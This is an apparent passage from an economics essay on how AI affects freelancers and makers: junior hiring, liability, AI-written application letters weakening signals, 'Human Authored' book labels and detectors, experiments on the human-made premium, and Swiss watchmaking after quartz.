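AI can help freelancers learn new skills as well as replace their work. Imteyaz and colleagues surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20, and found that many used AI to plan their learning and try out unfamiliar skills. But the freelancers mostly learned what would win them work soon, which the researchers call "learning as survival". They also struggled to prove to clients what they had learned, since studying with a chatbot produces no certificate or reference. Taking a paid job to practise a new skill is risky because low ratings can do lasting harm.

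Employers could train beginners instead, because they can recover the cost over several years, but many are asking for more experience. The consultancy PwC analysed over a billion job advertisements and found that entry-level jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI increasingly require skills once expected of senior staff (Fortune, 2026).

Evidence on whether AI is reducing junior hiring is mixed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite a 13% fall in junior hiring at American companies that adopted AI, but effects of less than 1% in Denmark. In Britain, entry-level hiring has fallen roughly in line with all hiring, which was down 14% in the year to April 2026, according to LinkedIn and the AI & the Future of Work Unit's *Entry-level hiring in the UK* (2026). That looks more like the effect of a weak economy than of AI. But hiring fell about twice as much for entry-level graphic designers (28%)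 and junior software engineers (27%).

If fewer beginners become specialists, established specialists will face fewer new rivals and may be able to charge more. The Montreal translator could benefit. Unlike a new graduate who wants to translate patents, she still has income from general work to pay for a year of learning patent law, and a professional record that may persuade a first client to hire her.

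## Trust: who answers for the work, and who made it

A professional record helps the Montreal translator because most of her clients cannot judge her work. A hospital that orders a French consent form may have nobody who can tell whether the French is right, so it has to rely on something other than the text, such as her record.

"Trust" can mean three things here. Clients may want reliability, meaning a low chance of mistakes; liability, meaning that somebody has to pay or answer for a mistake; or human origin, because they care whether a person did the work. AI companies can compete on reliability and, where the law allows, on liability. They cannot supply human origin, though anyone can falsely claim it.

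### Reliability and liability

Reliability may be easier to prove for a model than for a person. If a model translates 3,000 test documents without a serious error, a client can be about 95% confident that it makes serious errors in fewer than one in a thousand documents. A translator who does 200 documents a year would need fifteen years to produce the same evidence. The test only counts if the client's documents resemble the test documents and the AI company doesn't change the model afterwards, though a translator also changes over fifteen years.

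Liability is partly a matter of money. Suppose a serious error in a consent form leads to $200,000 in damages.

| | Translator | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the translation | $150 | $1 |
| Chance of a serious error | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Average damages per form | $20 | $100 |
| Total cost | $170 | $101 |

The model makes five times as many serious errors, yet an AI company could promise to cover all the damages, charge a little over $101, and still undercut her. If the model made one error in 1,000, its total would be $201 and she would keep the work. Her advantage therefore shrinks as models improve, and it can disappear well before they are as accurate as she is. Her own guarantee is also weak, because few freelancers could pay $200,000 without insurance.

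However, a professional puts some things at risk that a company cannot. A careless doctor can lose her licence and her career. In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) call work "accountability labor" when it is valuable because the worker bears the risk of her own judgement. Their examples include lawyers, physicians and licensed engineers. They argue that such work keeps a minimum level of demand, whatever the economics, because the law requires a licensed person.

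### Jobs or signatures

How much work a legal requirement protects depends on what it requires a person to do. Illinois enacted a law in August 2025 that bars companies from offering psychotherapy by AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork such as scheduling and billing, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law reserves time with clients for therapists, so if twice as many people want therapy, Illinois needs roughly twice as many hours of therapists' time. It does not guarantee demand for therapists, since residents can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot.

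California chose a narrower rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse to cover treatment as medically unnecessary. AI can still sort the requests and prepare the files. The reviewer has to consider the patient's own clinical history, and the number of reviewing jobs depends on how long that takes.

Signing off on a decision can take very little time. In 2023, before California's rule, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At that speed, one doctor could get through 300,000 requests in 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of work. At ten minutes each, the same requests would occupy about 150 doctors for the full two months. A rule that requires only a signature can therefore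 give a few people secure and possibly well-paid work but protect hardly any jobs overall.

McGurk and Khachaturov call "liability laundering" the main risk in accountability work. The phrase fits a professional who takes the blame for decisions she had no real chance to examine. She is selling her licence more than her skill, and the price may be low if many other licence holders would also sign.

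This kind of protection also lasts only as long as the law does. It does not cover most of the Montreal translator's work, because Quebec reserves the title of certified translator for members of her professional order but lets anyone translate. Clients need someone like her for a certified translation, but not for a staff handbook.

### When anyone can write a good letter

Without a licence or a guarantee, a freelancer has to persuade strangers that she is good. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an otherwise useless effort can do this. Suppose standing out from other applicants is worth $26 to a programmer. A good programmer understands the job quickly and can write a tailored letter with $10 worth of effort, while a weak one would need $40 worth. Only the good programmer will bother, so the letter is a reliable sign of ability even if the employer has no use for good writing.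 Once AI writes the letter for free, both programmers send one, and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect among coding jobs on Freelancer.com. They used a language model to score how closely each application letter matched the job post, and click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before AI writing tools spread, a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was a useful signal to employers because it reflected effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to finish the job successfully.

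Employers then became much less willing to pay for a tailored letter, and a good letter no longer predicted a finished job. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market using the earlier data and then removed the letters from the model. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Able workers lost out partly because they tended to have higher costs and could not compete on price once employers stopped recognising their ability. Employers as a group lost very little, because cheaper hires made up for worse ones, so they may feel little pressure to fix the problem.

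These hiring figures come from a simulation in which letters carry no information. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids for 114,244 web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same platform, which launched its AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. After the launch, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, but they found no change in total hiring or wages. Workers had used the tool for only about a sixth of all letters, and the data end five months after the launch, so the full effect may have come later.

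The link also weakened for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell them apart from the others. An applicant who spent an hour writing her own letter lost much of the benefit because other people had stopped writing theirs.

Employers turned to reputation instead. The link between replies and the platform's reputation score, which reflects past reviews, grew 22% stronger. This favours established freelancers over newcomers. It may not help employers much, since Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. The shift also may not have lasted, since ratings and other signs of skill together lost importance in the Upwork data that Siddiq and Zhang followed until 2026.

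Among applicants who used AI, those who spent longer editing the draft received more offers, although they may have spent longer because they were more interested in the job.

### Credence goods and the market for lemons

An employer who hires a bad programmer usually finds out when the program fails, but a reader who buys a novel may never find out whether a person wrote it. Economists call something a credence good if it has a quality the buyer cannot check even after buying it. Human origin is such a quality in a novel, an illustration or a recorded song, but not in a haircut or a concert, where the customer can watch the person at work.

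Credence goods are open to a problem that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970, using the market for used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars stop selling at that price, so the average car gets worse and the price falls further.

The same can happen to work sold as human-made. Suppose buyers value a human-made item at $30 and a synthetic one at $10. If a fraction q of the "human-made" labels are true, a labelled item is worth on average

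30q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 20q

dollars to a buyer, and that is what buyers pay. A human maker whose cost is $20 an item can survive only if 10 + 20q is at least 20, so at least half of the labels have to be true. The table starts with 100 honest items and adds false ones.

| False labels | Share of labels that are true | Price of a labelled item | Honest maker's profit | Gain from labelling a synthetic item falsely |
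|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $30.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| 50 | 67% | $23.33 | $3.33 | $13.33 |
| 100 | 50% | $20.00 | $0 | $10.00 |
| 150 | 40% | $18.00 | −$2.00 | $8.00 |

In the last row, the honest makers leave the market, so every remaining label is false and the price drops to $10. Buyers would still pay $30 for human work that costs $20 to make, but they can no longer get it.

The decline can start earlier if some makers have higher costs. Suppose half of the 100 honest items cost $24 each to make and the other half $15. With 50 false labels, the price of $23.33 is too low for the makers of the $24 items. After they leave, only half of the labels are true, and the price falls to $20. The first to leave are the makers who spend the most time on each piece, and they may be the ones buyers wanted to find when they looked for the label.

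The last column shows why a trustworthy label is hard to keep. People gain most from lying when everyone else is honest. Cynthia Zhu, co-founder of the music company HeartMuLa, similarly argues in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) that the "human-first" label some musicians give their songs becomes worth faking as it starts to win listeners.

The example assumes that buyers know how many labels are false. If they don't, they may keep paying $30 for years and then abandon the label after a scandal. Strong sales of labelled work are therefore poor evidence that the labels are true.

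### What the labels on books check

Labels for human-made work are most developed for books so far. Three writers' organisations run linked schemes called Human Authored, and a British company, Books by People, runs a separate one.

The American scheme is open to anyone with a book published in the United States. According to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, authors prove their identity, sign a licence agreement for each title and, if they are not members, pay $10. In Britain, the Society of Authors relies on a signed declaration, as the law firm Wiggin explains in *AI and Copyright*. In Canada, where the scheme opened in November 2026, the Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* requires members to make a legal declaration.

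Books by People deals with publishers and asks more of them. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Lanserer merkeordning for KI-fri litteratur* reports that publishers must register and give an interview. According to Books by People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World*, the company then reviews accounts of how the author created each book, the manuscript's history and what it calls "signature analysis".

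| Label | Who can apply | Basis for the label | AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | Authors of books published in the US | Signed agreement and identity check | Spelling and grammar fixes, very general outlining |
| Society of Authors | Members | Signed declaration | Spelling and grammar checks, brainstorming, research |
| Writers' Union of Canada | Members, for books they wrote alone | Legal declaration | Spelling and grammar checks, brainstorming, outlining, research |
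| Books by People | Publishers | Review of the writing process | Some assistance, such as spelling and grammar checks |

Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* describes authors submitting their work for third-party verification, but the outside company verifies only the author's identity. The article cites the Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, as saying that over 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles. In *Human Authored*, Dillon (2026) reports more than 1,400 authors and 2,000 books in the first six months of the British scheme. These figures show that authors want the label, but not whether readers pay more for it.

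The UK Intellectual Property Office approves the Books by People trademark and its rules but does not inspect the books, though registration is easy to mistake for a government guarantee. The office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/028* (2026) announced in July that the registrar had provisionally accepted the mark's rules. The office had registered the mark by October, according to yam News's *買書還要驗明正身？英國推「真人寫作」認證* (2026), a Taiwanese news article that cites WIRED. Five publishers had joined by then, and the first marked books were due by the end of the year.

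### Promises, detectors and drafts

The Authors Guild rejects the criticism that its scheme is just an honour system. It points out that publishers also rely on an author's signed promise that a book is original, and don't investigate before signing the contract. An author who breaks the promise may have to pay substantial damages. The Guild also keeps a public database and, according to its press release, normally limits each author to ten titles a year, which makes the label less useful to anyone who produces AI books in bulk.

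The Guild says that the risks of misusing its mark will outweigh any benefit. Whether they do depends on how often it catches people. If a false label brings an author an extra $2,000 and the Guild discovers one false label in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed $200,000 to deter someone who cares only about money. Most authors care about more than money, and a signed promise and the fear of disgrace may be enough to deter them. The system is weakest against the few who could register many books under several names, so checking identities is useful even if nobody reads the text.

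The Guild says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI writing. Even a detector that rarely accuses honest authors can do more harm than good. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 books are honestly labelled and that the detector wrongly accuses 1% of honest authors, or nine people. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, detection software recognised only 3% of AI passages once the model had trained on an author's books. At that rate, it would catch three of the 100 dishonest authors, and three-quarters of the people it accused would be innocent.

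Drafts are better evidence because a human author normally has them, while a cheat has to invent them. According to BNN Bloomberg's *How Canadian publishers are pushing back against AI* (2026), the Montreal publisher Les Éditions du Boréal dropped a prize-winning debut novelist in October 2026 after an analysis of document metadata found evidence that he had used AI while writing. Metadata is the hidden record of how and when somebody made or changed a file. The novelist admitted consulting AI for research but insisted that it had written none of the book. The publisher did not say which metadata it meant.

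All three Human Authored schemes allow AI for research, so a file showing that an author consulted a chatbot does not prove that he broke their rules. Somebody has to establish what he asked for and what went into the text.

Drafts may also lose their value as evidence, as tailored letters did, because a model that can write a novel can also write four clumsier versions of it, with crossings-out and notes to self. Evidence that other people hold, such as an editor's dated emails about chapters the author later cut, should be harder to fake. The Montreal translator's twenty years of arguments with her novelist would convince almost anyone, but a first-time author working alone may have only her own files.

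### How much AI a human-made book can contain

Even perfect evidence of how a book was written would not settle which uses of AI a certificate should allow. The Authors Guild's press release allowed AI for brainstorming and outlining as long as it generated none of the text. Its current FAQ accepts outlining only "at a very high level" and considers AI help with characters and plot to be outside the spirit of the scheme. The Writers' Union of Canada lists brainstorming and outlining among the acceptable uses. A novelist who lets a model work out her plot and then writes every sentence herself seems to qualify in Canada but to go against the spirit of the American scheme, although the two schemes share a name.

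In *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Canadian union says that it cannot advise individual authors on whether a book qualifies, so they have to judge for themselves. Two honest authors could easily reach different answers, which means some labels will be misleading even though no one was dishonest.

McGurk and Khachaturov suggest asking whether a person's judgement, attention or authorship is part of what the customer is paying for. This test works well at the extremes. Readers don't buy a novel for its index, so an AI-made index does no harm, while a reader who buys a memoir is paying for the author's own account of her life. Plots are harder to judge, because some readers of detective stories care about little besides the plot.

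Some musicians want a much stricter standard. In Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026), Jeffrey Anthony describes a certificate that excludes generative AI, pitch correction and software that tidies up a player's timing. His Musical Form Institute is seeking to register its own mark in the US. A rule like this is clearer, but it also excludes many recordings that most listeners would call human-made.

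### Who should have to prove it

There is a good economic case for public verification, because the harm from a false label is shared among all the honest makers. When the first false label joins 100 true ones in the earlier example, the price falls from $30 to about $29.80. Together the honest makers lose nearly $20, almost exactly what the cheat gains, but each loses only about 20 cents, so none of them would spend more than that to expose the false label.

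McGurk and Khachaturov argue from bargaining power. If buyers pay extra only for human work that somebody has verified, whoever controls the verification controls who gets the extra money. They want verification systems that workers can take from one platform to another, that outsiders can audit and that protect privacy. They also cite the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who worked out that certifiers tend to appear only when there is a large gap between what sellers claim and what buyers can check, the market is big enough to cover the fixed costs, and buyers can coordinate. McGurk and Khachaturov think AI is bringing about all three conditions. The market for novels may well be big enough, but a market of a few dozen people who buy hand-drawn maps probably isn't, and many niche workers hope to sell in markets like that.

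Zhu proposes a cheaper approach for music. Distributors already make artists agree to terms when they upload a song, so they could add specific statements about AI and close the accounts of people who lie. Anthony replies that a distributor who accuses a customer of lying will soon need investigations, an appeals process and lawyers, and that the customer can take the song to a less strict distributor. The objection is sound, though Anthony has his own certificate to promote.

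The main argument against demanding proof is that it burdens the wrong people. In *What "Human Authored" Means… to Humans*, Degen (2026), who spent half a year working on the Canadian scheme, regards the label as a promise to readers. He has years of drafts but does not want to enter what he calls the "prove you're human" sweepstakes. He complains that amateur investigators feed other people's books into detectors, and says much of this has targeted emerging authors of colour.

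Labels can also cast suspicion on unlabelled work. The novelist Graham Edwards registered his recent books with the British scheme, which accepts only titles from 2020 onwards. In *Proud to be a Human Author* (2026), he worries that readers will take his older, unlabelled books for AI work, although he wrote them before AI could have. An author who refuses on principle to join any scheme would have the same problem with all her books. As labels become more common, authors have less choice about whether to use them.

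Requiring labels on AI work instead would spare honest authors the trouble of labelling human work. The Authors Guild also wants this, and Dillon reports that writers' organisations across Europe are frustrated that governments have not required AI developers to label AI work. But a rule that relies on sellers to disclose their AI use will mostly affect those who would not have hidden it. Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026).

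Random checks could reduce the cost of proof. Suppose it costs $100 to examine the history of one item in the earlier example. Examining every item would ruin honest makers, who earn only $10 on each. If an inspector examines one item in twenty and fines cheats $500, a false label costs $25 on average and gains at most $20, so lying no longer pays. The inspections cost an average of $5 an item, which honest makers could just afford or a public body could cover. This works only if inspectors nearly always recognise a fake and hardly ever condemn honest work, since one wrong verdict could end an honest maker's career.

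The Canadian scheme accepts translations of books, so the Montreal translator could join it if she became a member of the union. Her novelist knows who did the work without a label, but readers might value one. There is no such label for the manuals, handbooks and newsletters that used to make up most of her work, and the companies that ordered them would have little reason to pay for one.

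## Paying more because a person made it

Labels like Human Authored are worth the trouble only if buyers will pay more for something they know a person made. That extra amount is the human-made premium. Researchers can measure it by showing one group of buyers an item labelled as human work and another group the same item labelled as AI work, then comparing how much each group would pay on average. If the first group would pay $22 for a print and the second $15, the premium is $7.

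A printmaker may not be able to collect the whole $7. If buyers would pay $20 for the print with no label, labelling it human-made adds only $2. The other $5 is a penalty on AI work, and she benefits from it only when buyers know that her rivals' prints come from AI.

### Five reasons to pay more

Suppose a woman pays $60 for a mug from a local potter when a factory sells one that looks the same for $15. She could have any of five reasons for paying the extra $45, and a different discovery would remove each one.

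| Reason | What she is paying for | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | The hours and skill that went into the mug | Learning that a machine did most of the work |
| Connection | Having something from a person she knows or admires | Learning that an assistant made it |
| Uniqueness | Owning a mug that is slightly unlike any other | A factory that varies every mug |
| Status | Guests who recognise the potter's work | Copies that guests can't tell from the original |
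| Concern for workers | Helping the potter to make a living | The potter becoming rich |

Connection can be the hardest of these to define. Behavioral Scientist's *When Robots Paint* describes the idea that makers leave an intangible "essence" of themselves in their work. This would explain why people care who made a copy even when the copies are identical.

Effort is easier to show to a buyer, but people selling AI-generated work can show it too. In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2024) surveyed 70 people, mostly students, about signs of effort in creative work. Respondents recognised videos of the process most often. Signs of effort also improved their opinion of AI-generated work, so a seller who films herself writing and rejecting prompts may earn some of the same credit.

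### Ratings under human and AI labels

People rate creative work lower when they think AI made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 people in total judged creative writing. They gave lower ratings to pieces labelled as written by an AI model or by a person with AI's help, and found them less authentic. The researchers tried several ways to soften the reaction, and none removed it.

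The average fall was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. If readers would also pay 6.2% less, a novel worth $20 to them with a human label would be worth $18.76 with an AI label. A publisher could sell AI novels for $10 and still offer most of these readers the better deal.

Some experiments have found much larger effects. Columbia Business School describes research by Blaine Horton and Sheena Iyengar in which people in one exercise valued art 62% less when it was labelled as AI-made. But human work gained value only when participants saw it beside AI-labelled art. Buyers may therefore pay extra for a human-made picture on a website full of AI pictures, but may not do so in a painter's studio, where they have no reason to think about AI.

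For advertising and campaign text, by contrast, MIT Sloan reports that people favoured writing they knew was human but showed no aversion to writing they knew was AI-generated. If the same were true of the print in the example, the whole $7 would be a bonus for human work. A seller can collect that bonus by labelling her work as human-made, even if AI sellers don't label theirs.

### What people pay

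In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked readers to rate a story and also measured what they would give up for it, since a rating requires no sacrifice. The readers, 654 Americans, saw the first part of a story about a professor troubled by AI. GPT-4 had written it in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half of the readers believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew ChatGPT had.

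The story broke off as the professor began to answer a student's email. To read the ending, participants could offer part of a 50-cent bonus, or up to six minutes of work copying out text. Whether they got it then depended on a random price, as in the game experiment described earlier, so they had no reason to misstate what the ending was worth to them.

Readers who knew about ChatGPT rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, and some of the largest drops were in authenticity and literary merit. But average offers of money differed by only 0.2 cents, about 1%, and offers of work by about two seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant.

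More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Of these, 81% said it was more meaningful and 64% said they cared about writers' livelihoods. Those in this group who saw the story labelled as AI rated it half a standard deviation lower than those who did not, but offered about as much to finish reading it. This is a reason to doubt surveys such as *Struggle Premium*, in which 72.9% said they would pay more for human-made work but nobody had to pay.

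The ratings and the offers of money may conflict less than they seem to. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending. At that rate, a fall of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings should reduce the average offer by about 1.3 cents, or 7 to 8%. The published statistics imply a margin of error of roughly two cents either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop that small, though it would almost certainly have detected a premium of 20%.

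The readers were also halfway through a story and may have wanted to know how it ended, whoever wrote it. Someone choosing a book in a shop hasn't started the story and may rely mainly on the author's name. Abel and Johnson add that people made their offers in private, so nobody could pay extra to be seen supporting human writers.

Real auctions of art have also failed to show a premium. In *Valuing AI Art*, Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) planned a laboratory auction of human and AI pictures, chosen so that people could not tell them apart. Their 2025 paper reports "consumer indifference between human and AI production" in its title.

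Hamburg University of Technology announced a larger version, *A Silver Lining?*, in July 2026, with Timo Heinrich as a fourth author. It covers art prints and mugs printed with haiku. The plan for the experiment, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), called for about 1,000 British adults, each with £12 to spend, to bid in groups of four. The highest bidder would pay the second-highest bid. Because a winner's own bid never sets the price she pays, people do best to bid what the item is worth to them.

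The researchers predicted lower bids under the AI label for both products, despite the earlier indifference, but a prediction is not evidence of a premium. They planned to recruit enough bidders to detect a difference of about 58 pence. They also excluded famous works and signed pictures, which makes the test fairer but removes most of the connection with a maker, because bidders in the human group would not know who made the picture, only that a person did.

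Music provides the clearest case of an AI label lowering what people say they would pay. In *When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026), 1,248 German-speaking listeners heard pop and electronic dance songs. Without labels, they were willing to pay as much for AI songs as for human ones. When they learned that AI had made a song, they were willing to pay less for it, mainly among pop listeners. In a separate study of dance music with 425 people, the label made no difference to ratings. One possible reason for the difference is that pop fans tend to follow singers, while people dancing at a party may not know or care who made the track.

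In the game market described earlier, where the designers were also strangers, buyers showed no detectable preference for human work either. These experiments mostly measure what buyers will pay for work by any person, but a niche worker usually hopes they will pay for her work in particular, which could be worth much more. The tenth publisher in the earlier example would pay $3,000 for one translator's version of a novel, but perhaps nothing extra for another human's.

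### Having what others cannot

Exclusivity, which can combine uniqueness and status, has produced larger effects than a human label. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes experiments he ran with the economist Kristof Madarasz, in which willingness to pay for a product roughly doubled when participants learned that some other people, chosen at random, would be unable to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they were not paying to impress anyone, and because the exclusion was random, it did not suggest that the product was especially good. They seem to have wanted the product more because others could not have it.

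With Graelin Mandel, Imas then tested whether AI involvement weakens this effect. They asked people to bid for physical art prints, and varied the descriptions of AI's role in making them and of how many copies existed. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to the value of an AI-made one. Imas thinks AI work feels reproducible however few copies the seller promises to make.

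If human and AI prints both sold for $50 when there were many copies, a one-of-a-kind human print would sell for $72 and a one-of-a-kind AI print for $60.50. The human-made premium in this example is $11.50, much less than the $22 that exclusivity adds to the human print. AI sellers can offer exclusivity too, though it adds less to the price of their prints.

Exclusivity also limits how much a maker can sell. A printmaker who could sell 100 copies at $50 each would earn far less by selling a single copy for $72. The effect is most useful to people who already make things one at a time, such as portrait painters and furniture makers. It does little for a novelist, who needs to sell the same book to thousands of readers.

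### What the product is for

The marketing researchers Stefano Puntoni, Christoph Fuchs and Armin Granulo offer one explanation of why people pay the premium for some purchases and not others. They distinguish functional consumption, in which people buy things for what those things do, from symbolic consumption, in which people buy things to express their tastes, beliefs or place in a group. Knowledge at Wharton describes their four studies, first published in 2021. When participants chose parts for a pair of glasses at equal prices, they preferred machine-made lenses, which they expected to be more uniform, but overwhelmingly preferred human-made frames because they wanted their glasses to look unusual.

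The same researchers asked people to imagine getting a tattoo from an artist or from a robot supervised by an artist, and having one removed by a doctor or by a robot supervised by a doctor. The results would be identical either way. People preferred a human for both jobs but were much more open to a robot for the removal. Someone who wants a tattoo may have nearly all the reasons in the mug example: a design nobody else has, hours of skilled work, friends who admire it, and perhaps an artist whose style she loves. Removal only has to leave clean skin. The artist may still lose part of the job, because a customer can bring a design from an AI model and pay only for the inking.

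A tax return is functional, and most people would not want an unusual one. A client may prefer an accountant because she makes fewer mistakes or will answer to the tax office, but the client is then paying for reliability and liability. If an AI company offered the same return with the same guarantee, few clients would pay extra for a person to prepare it. An accountant who knows her client's family and talks through their worries about retirement is also selling a personal relationship.

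A **novel** is a less clear case. A reader who has followed a writer for twenty years may feel she is hearing from someone she knows, while another reader just wants a thriller for a flight. Neither gets anything unique, since thousands of people have the same book. For the Montreal translator, a further problem is that readers who feel connected to a novel's author may not notice who translated it. They might pay more for the novelist's own words but nothing extra for a human translation, unless the novelist or the publisher insists on one.

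A nurse's visit to change a dressing is partly functional, and a capable robot might one day do that part better. But the patient may also want somebody to notice that she has stopped eating, or to sit with her for ten minutes. Imas includes nurses among the workers whose attention and warmth are part of what they provide. A visit from another person is a human-intrinsic good, meaning one that includes human work by definition, so no AI version could be identical in every other respect. However, the patient often isn't the one who pays. If an insurer pays only for a clean dressing, her wish for company may never lead to paid work for anyone.

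The distinction fits these cases better than it fits the experiments. Bidders in the laboratory were indifferent, even though art prints are among the most symbolic products. Advertising copy is functional for most readers, but they favoured it when they knew that a person had written it. Symbolic value may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for a large premium. The tattoo customer chooses her artist, wears the result for life and can tell people who made it, while the laboratory bidders were offered a small picture by a stranger.

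### Sales on a marketplace

Sales data show what people buy outside an experiment. CGTrader is an online marketplace where architects, game designers and video producers buy 3D models for their work. *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that one in six models uploaded to the site was AI-generated. These models accounted for only 2.6% of sales and $1 in every $90 of revenue between June 2025 and May 2026.

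At first sight this looks like a strong preference for human work, but several other things could explain it.

Buyers most likely prefer human-made 3D models because of their quality. CGTrader's chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, says that buyers don't hate AI but find the human models better. 5% of customers had tried an AI model and found it worked well, while 20% had tried one and found it inadequate. Buyers also use 3D models for a practical purpose, so the distinction between symbolic and functional consumption would predict little premium for human work here. For example, someone designing an office lobby needs a chair that displays properly, and few visitors will ask who modelled it.

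Price explains part of the gap in revenue. If AI models accounted for 2.6% of sales but only 1.1% of revenue, the average AI sale brought in about 42 cents for every dollar from the average human sale. AI models may be cheaper because they cost little to make, they are simpler, or buyers expect less of them.

Comparing AI models' share of revenue with their share of uploads, rather than their share of the whole catalogue, is also misleading, because CGTrader has allowed AI models for only about a year and its catalogue contains over two million models. If sellers uploaded 200,000 models in that year and one in six came from AI, AI models would make up about 1.7% of the catalogue by the end of it. With 2.6% of sales, they would be selling better than the average model. They would be selling worse than average only if total uploads exceeded about 310,000. New models may differ from old ones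 in other ways, for example because older models have had time to collect reviews.

Customers who are happy with AI-generated models also have less reason to visit a marketplace, because they can generate their own. Those who still shop at CGTrader may be the ones who were disappointed with AI. If so, AI-generated models could sell poorly on the site even while people use AI heavily elsewhere, and human modellers could be losing customers who never visit the site.

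The outcome was different on a marketplace for images. Total sales rose after the site allowed AI-generated art, and AI images displaced some of the human creators, according to a study by Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam described by Stanford Graduate School of Business. A buyer can judge a picture at a glance, but may find faults in a 3D model only after opening the file and trying to use it. This suggests that much of the human lead on CGTrader could disappear when AI models improve.

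### Whether the premium will last

The evidence so far doesn't show that people become more accepting of AI work as they get used to it, though they might in time, as most did with machine-woven clothes. Rogelberg cites Pew Research Center polls in which 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 38% in 2022. Abel and Johnson found that the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with readers' familiarity with AI. In Germany, Friedrichsen and colleagues found in 2018 and 2021 that most respondents were not averse to AI music, but most could not have heard much of it by then. The pop listeners who marked AI songs down in 2024 answered different questions, so the contrast doesn't prove that attitudes changed.

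Puntoni expects the preference to last and possibly to grow as machines do more. If people value handmade things partly because they are unusual, they should value them more once machines make nearly everything else. This argument is strongest when people pay more for uniqueness or status. Effort may be a less lasting reason to pay more, because someone who has never drawn a picture without AI may have little idea how long it takes.

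A more immediate threat is that buyers will mistake AI work for human work and pay the premium to its sellers. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-generated. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants also named their favourite picture. They judged their favourites human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. This was equally true when AI had made the favourite.

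Some people who disliked AI art still mistook it for human work. In every group, from the most hostile to AI art to the most enthusiastic, between a third and two-fifths of respondents chose an AI-generated favourite that they believed a person had made. AI-generated art made up 47% of favourites among the most hostile group and 60% among the most enthusiastic.

These respondents named a favourite after judging all the pictures, so some may have picked from those they already believed a person had made. But Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment on poetry, in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to credit a human. Some people apparently reason that if a work moves them, a person must have made it.

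Buyers who reason this way still pay the premium, but some of it goes to AI sellers. A collector who refuses to buy AI art but trusts her own eye will sometimes pay extra for an AI picture because she loves it and so assumes a person made it. Reliable labels would help but are hard to provide. The premium is safest where the buyer needs no label because she met the potter, sat in the tattoo artist's chair or commissioned the translation herself.

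Some buyers now want a person to paint a picture that AI has already generated. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* calls this "human washing". It gives artists paid work, but if the buyer only wants a faithful copy, any competent painter can make it, so the artist is back to competing on price.

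## Small-scale work that survived mechanisation

Machines overtook some trades long enough ago that we can see whether buyers kept paying for human work. British handloom weaving of cotton had almost disappeared by 1862, but Swiss watchmakers, musicians, Indian handloom weavers and some districts of small workshops survived competition from machines that did the basic job better or more cheaply. These trades vary widely in how many people they employ, what they pay and how much help they have needed.

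### Swiss watches after quartz

A mechanical watch keeps time with a spring and gears, and even a fine one drifts by seconds a day. A quartz watch counts the vibrations of a crystal and drifts by only a few seconds a month. According to Works in Progress' *Watch men* (2025), the Japanese company Seiko launched the first quartz wristwatch in 1969 for $1,250, about the price of a Toyota Corolla. Ten years later, Seiko had cut its prices to 2–3% of that. A quartz movement (the mechanism inside the case) now costs about a dollar.

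The Swiss watch industry employed around 90,000 people in 1970 and just over 30,000 in 1984, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry. Quartz was only one cause of the decline. Japanese firms had first grown by mass-producing good mechanical watches, as the historian Pierre-Yves Donzé notes, and exchange rates favoured their exports in the 1970s.

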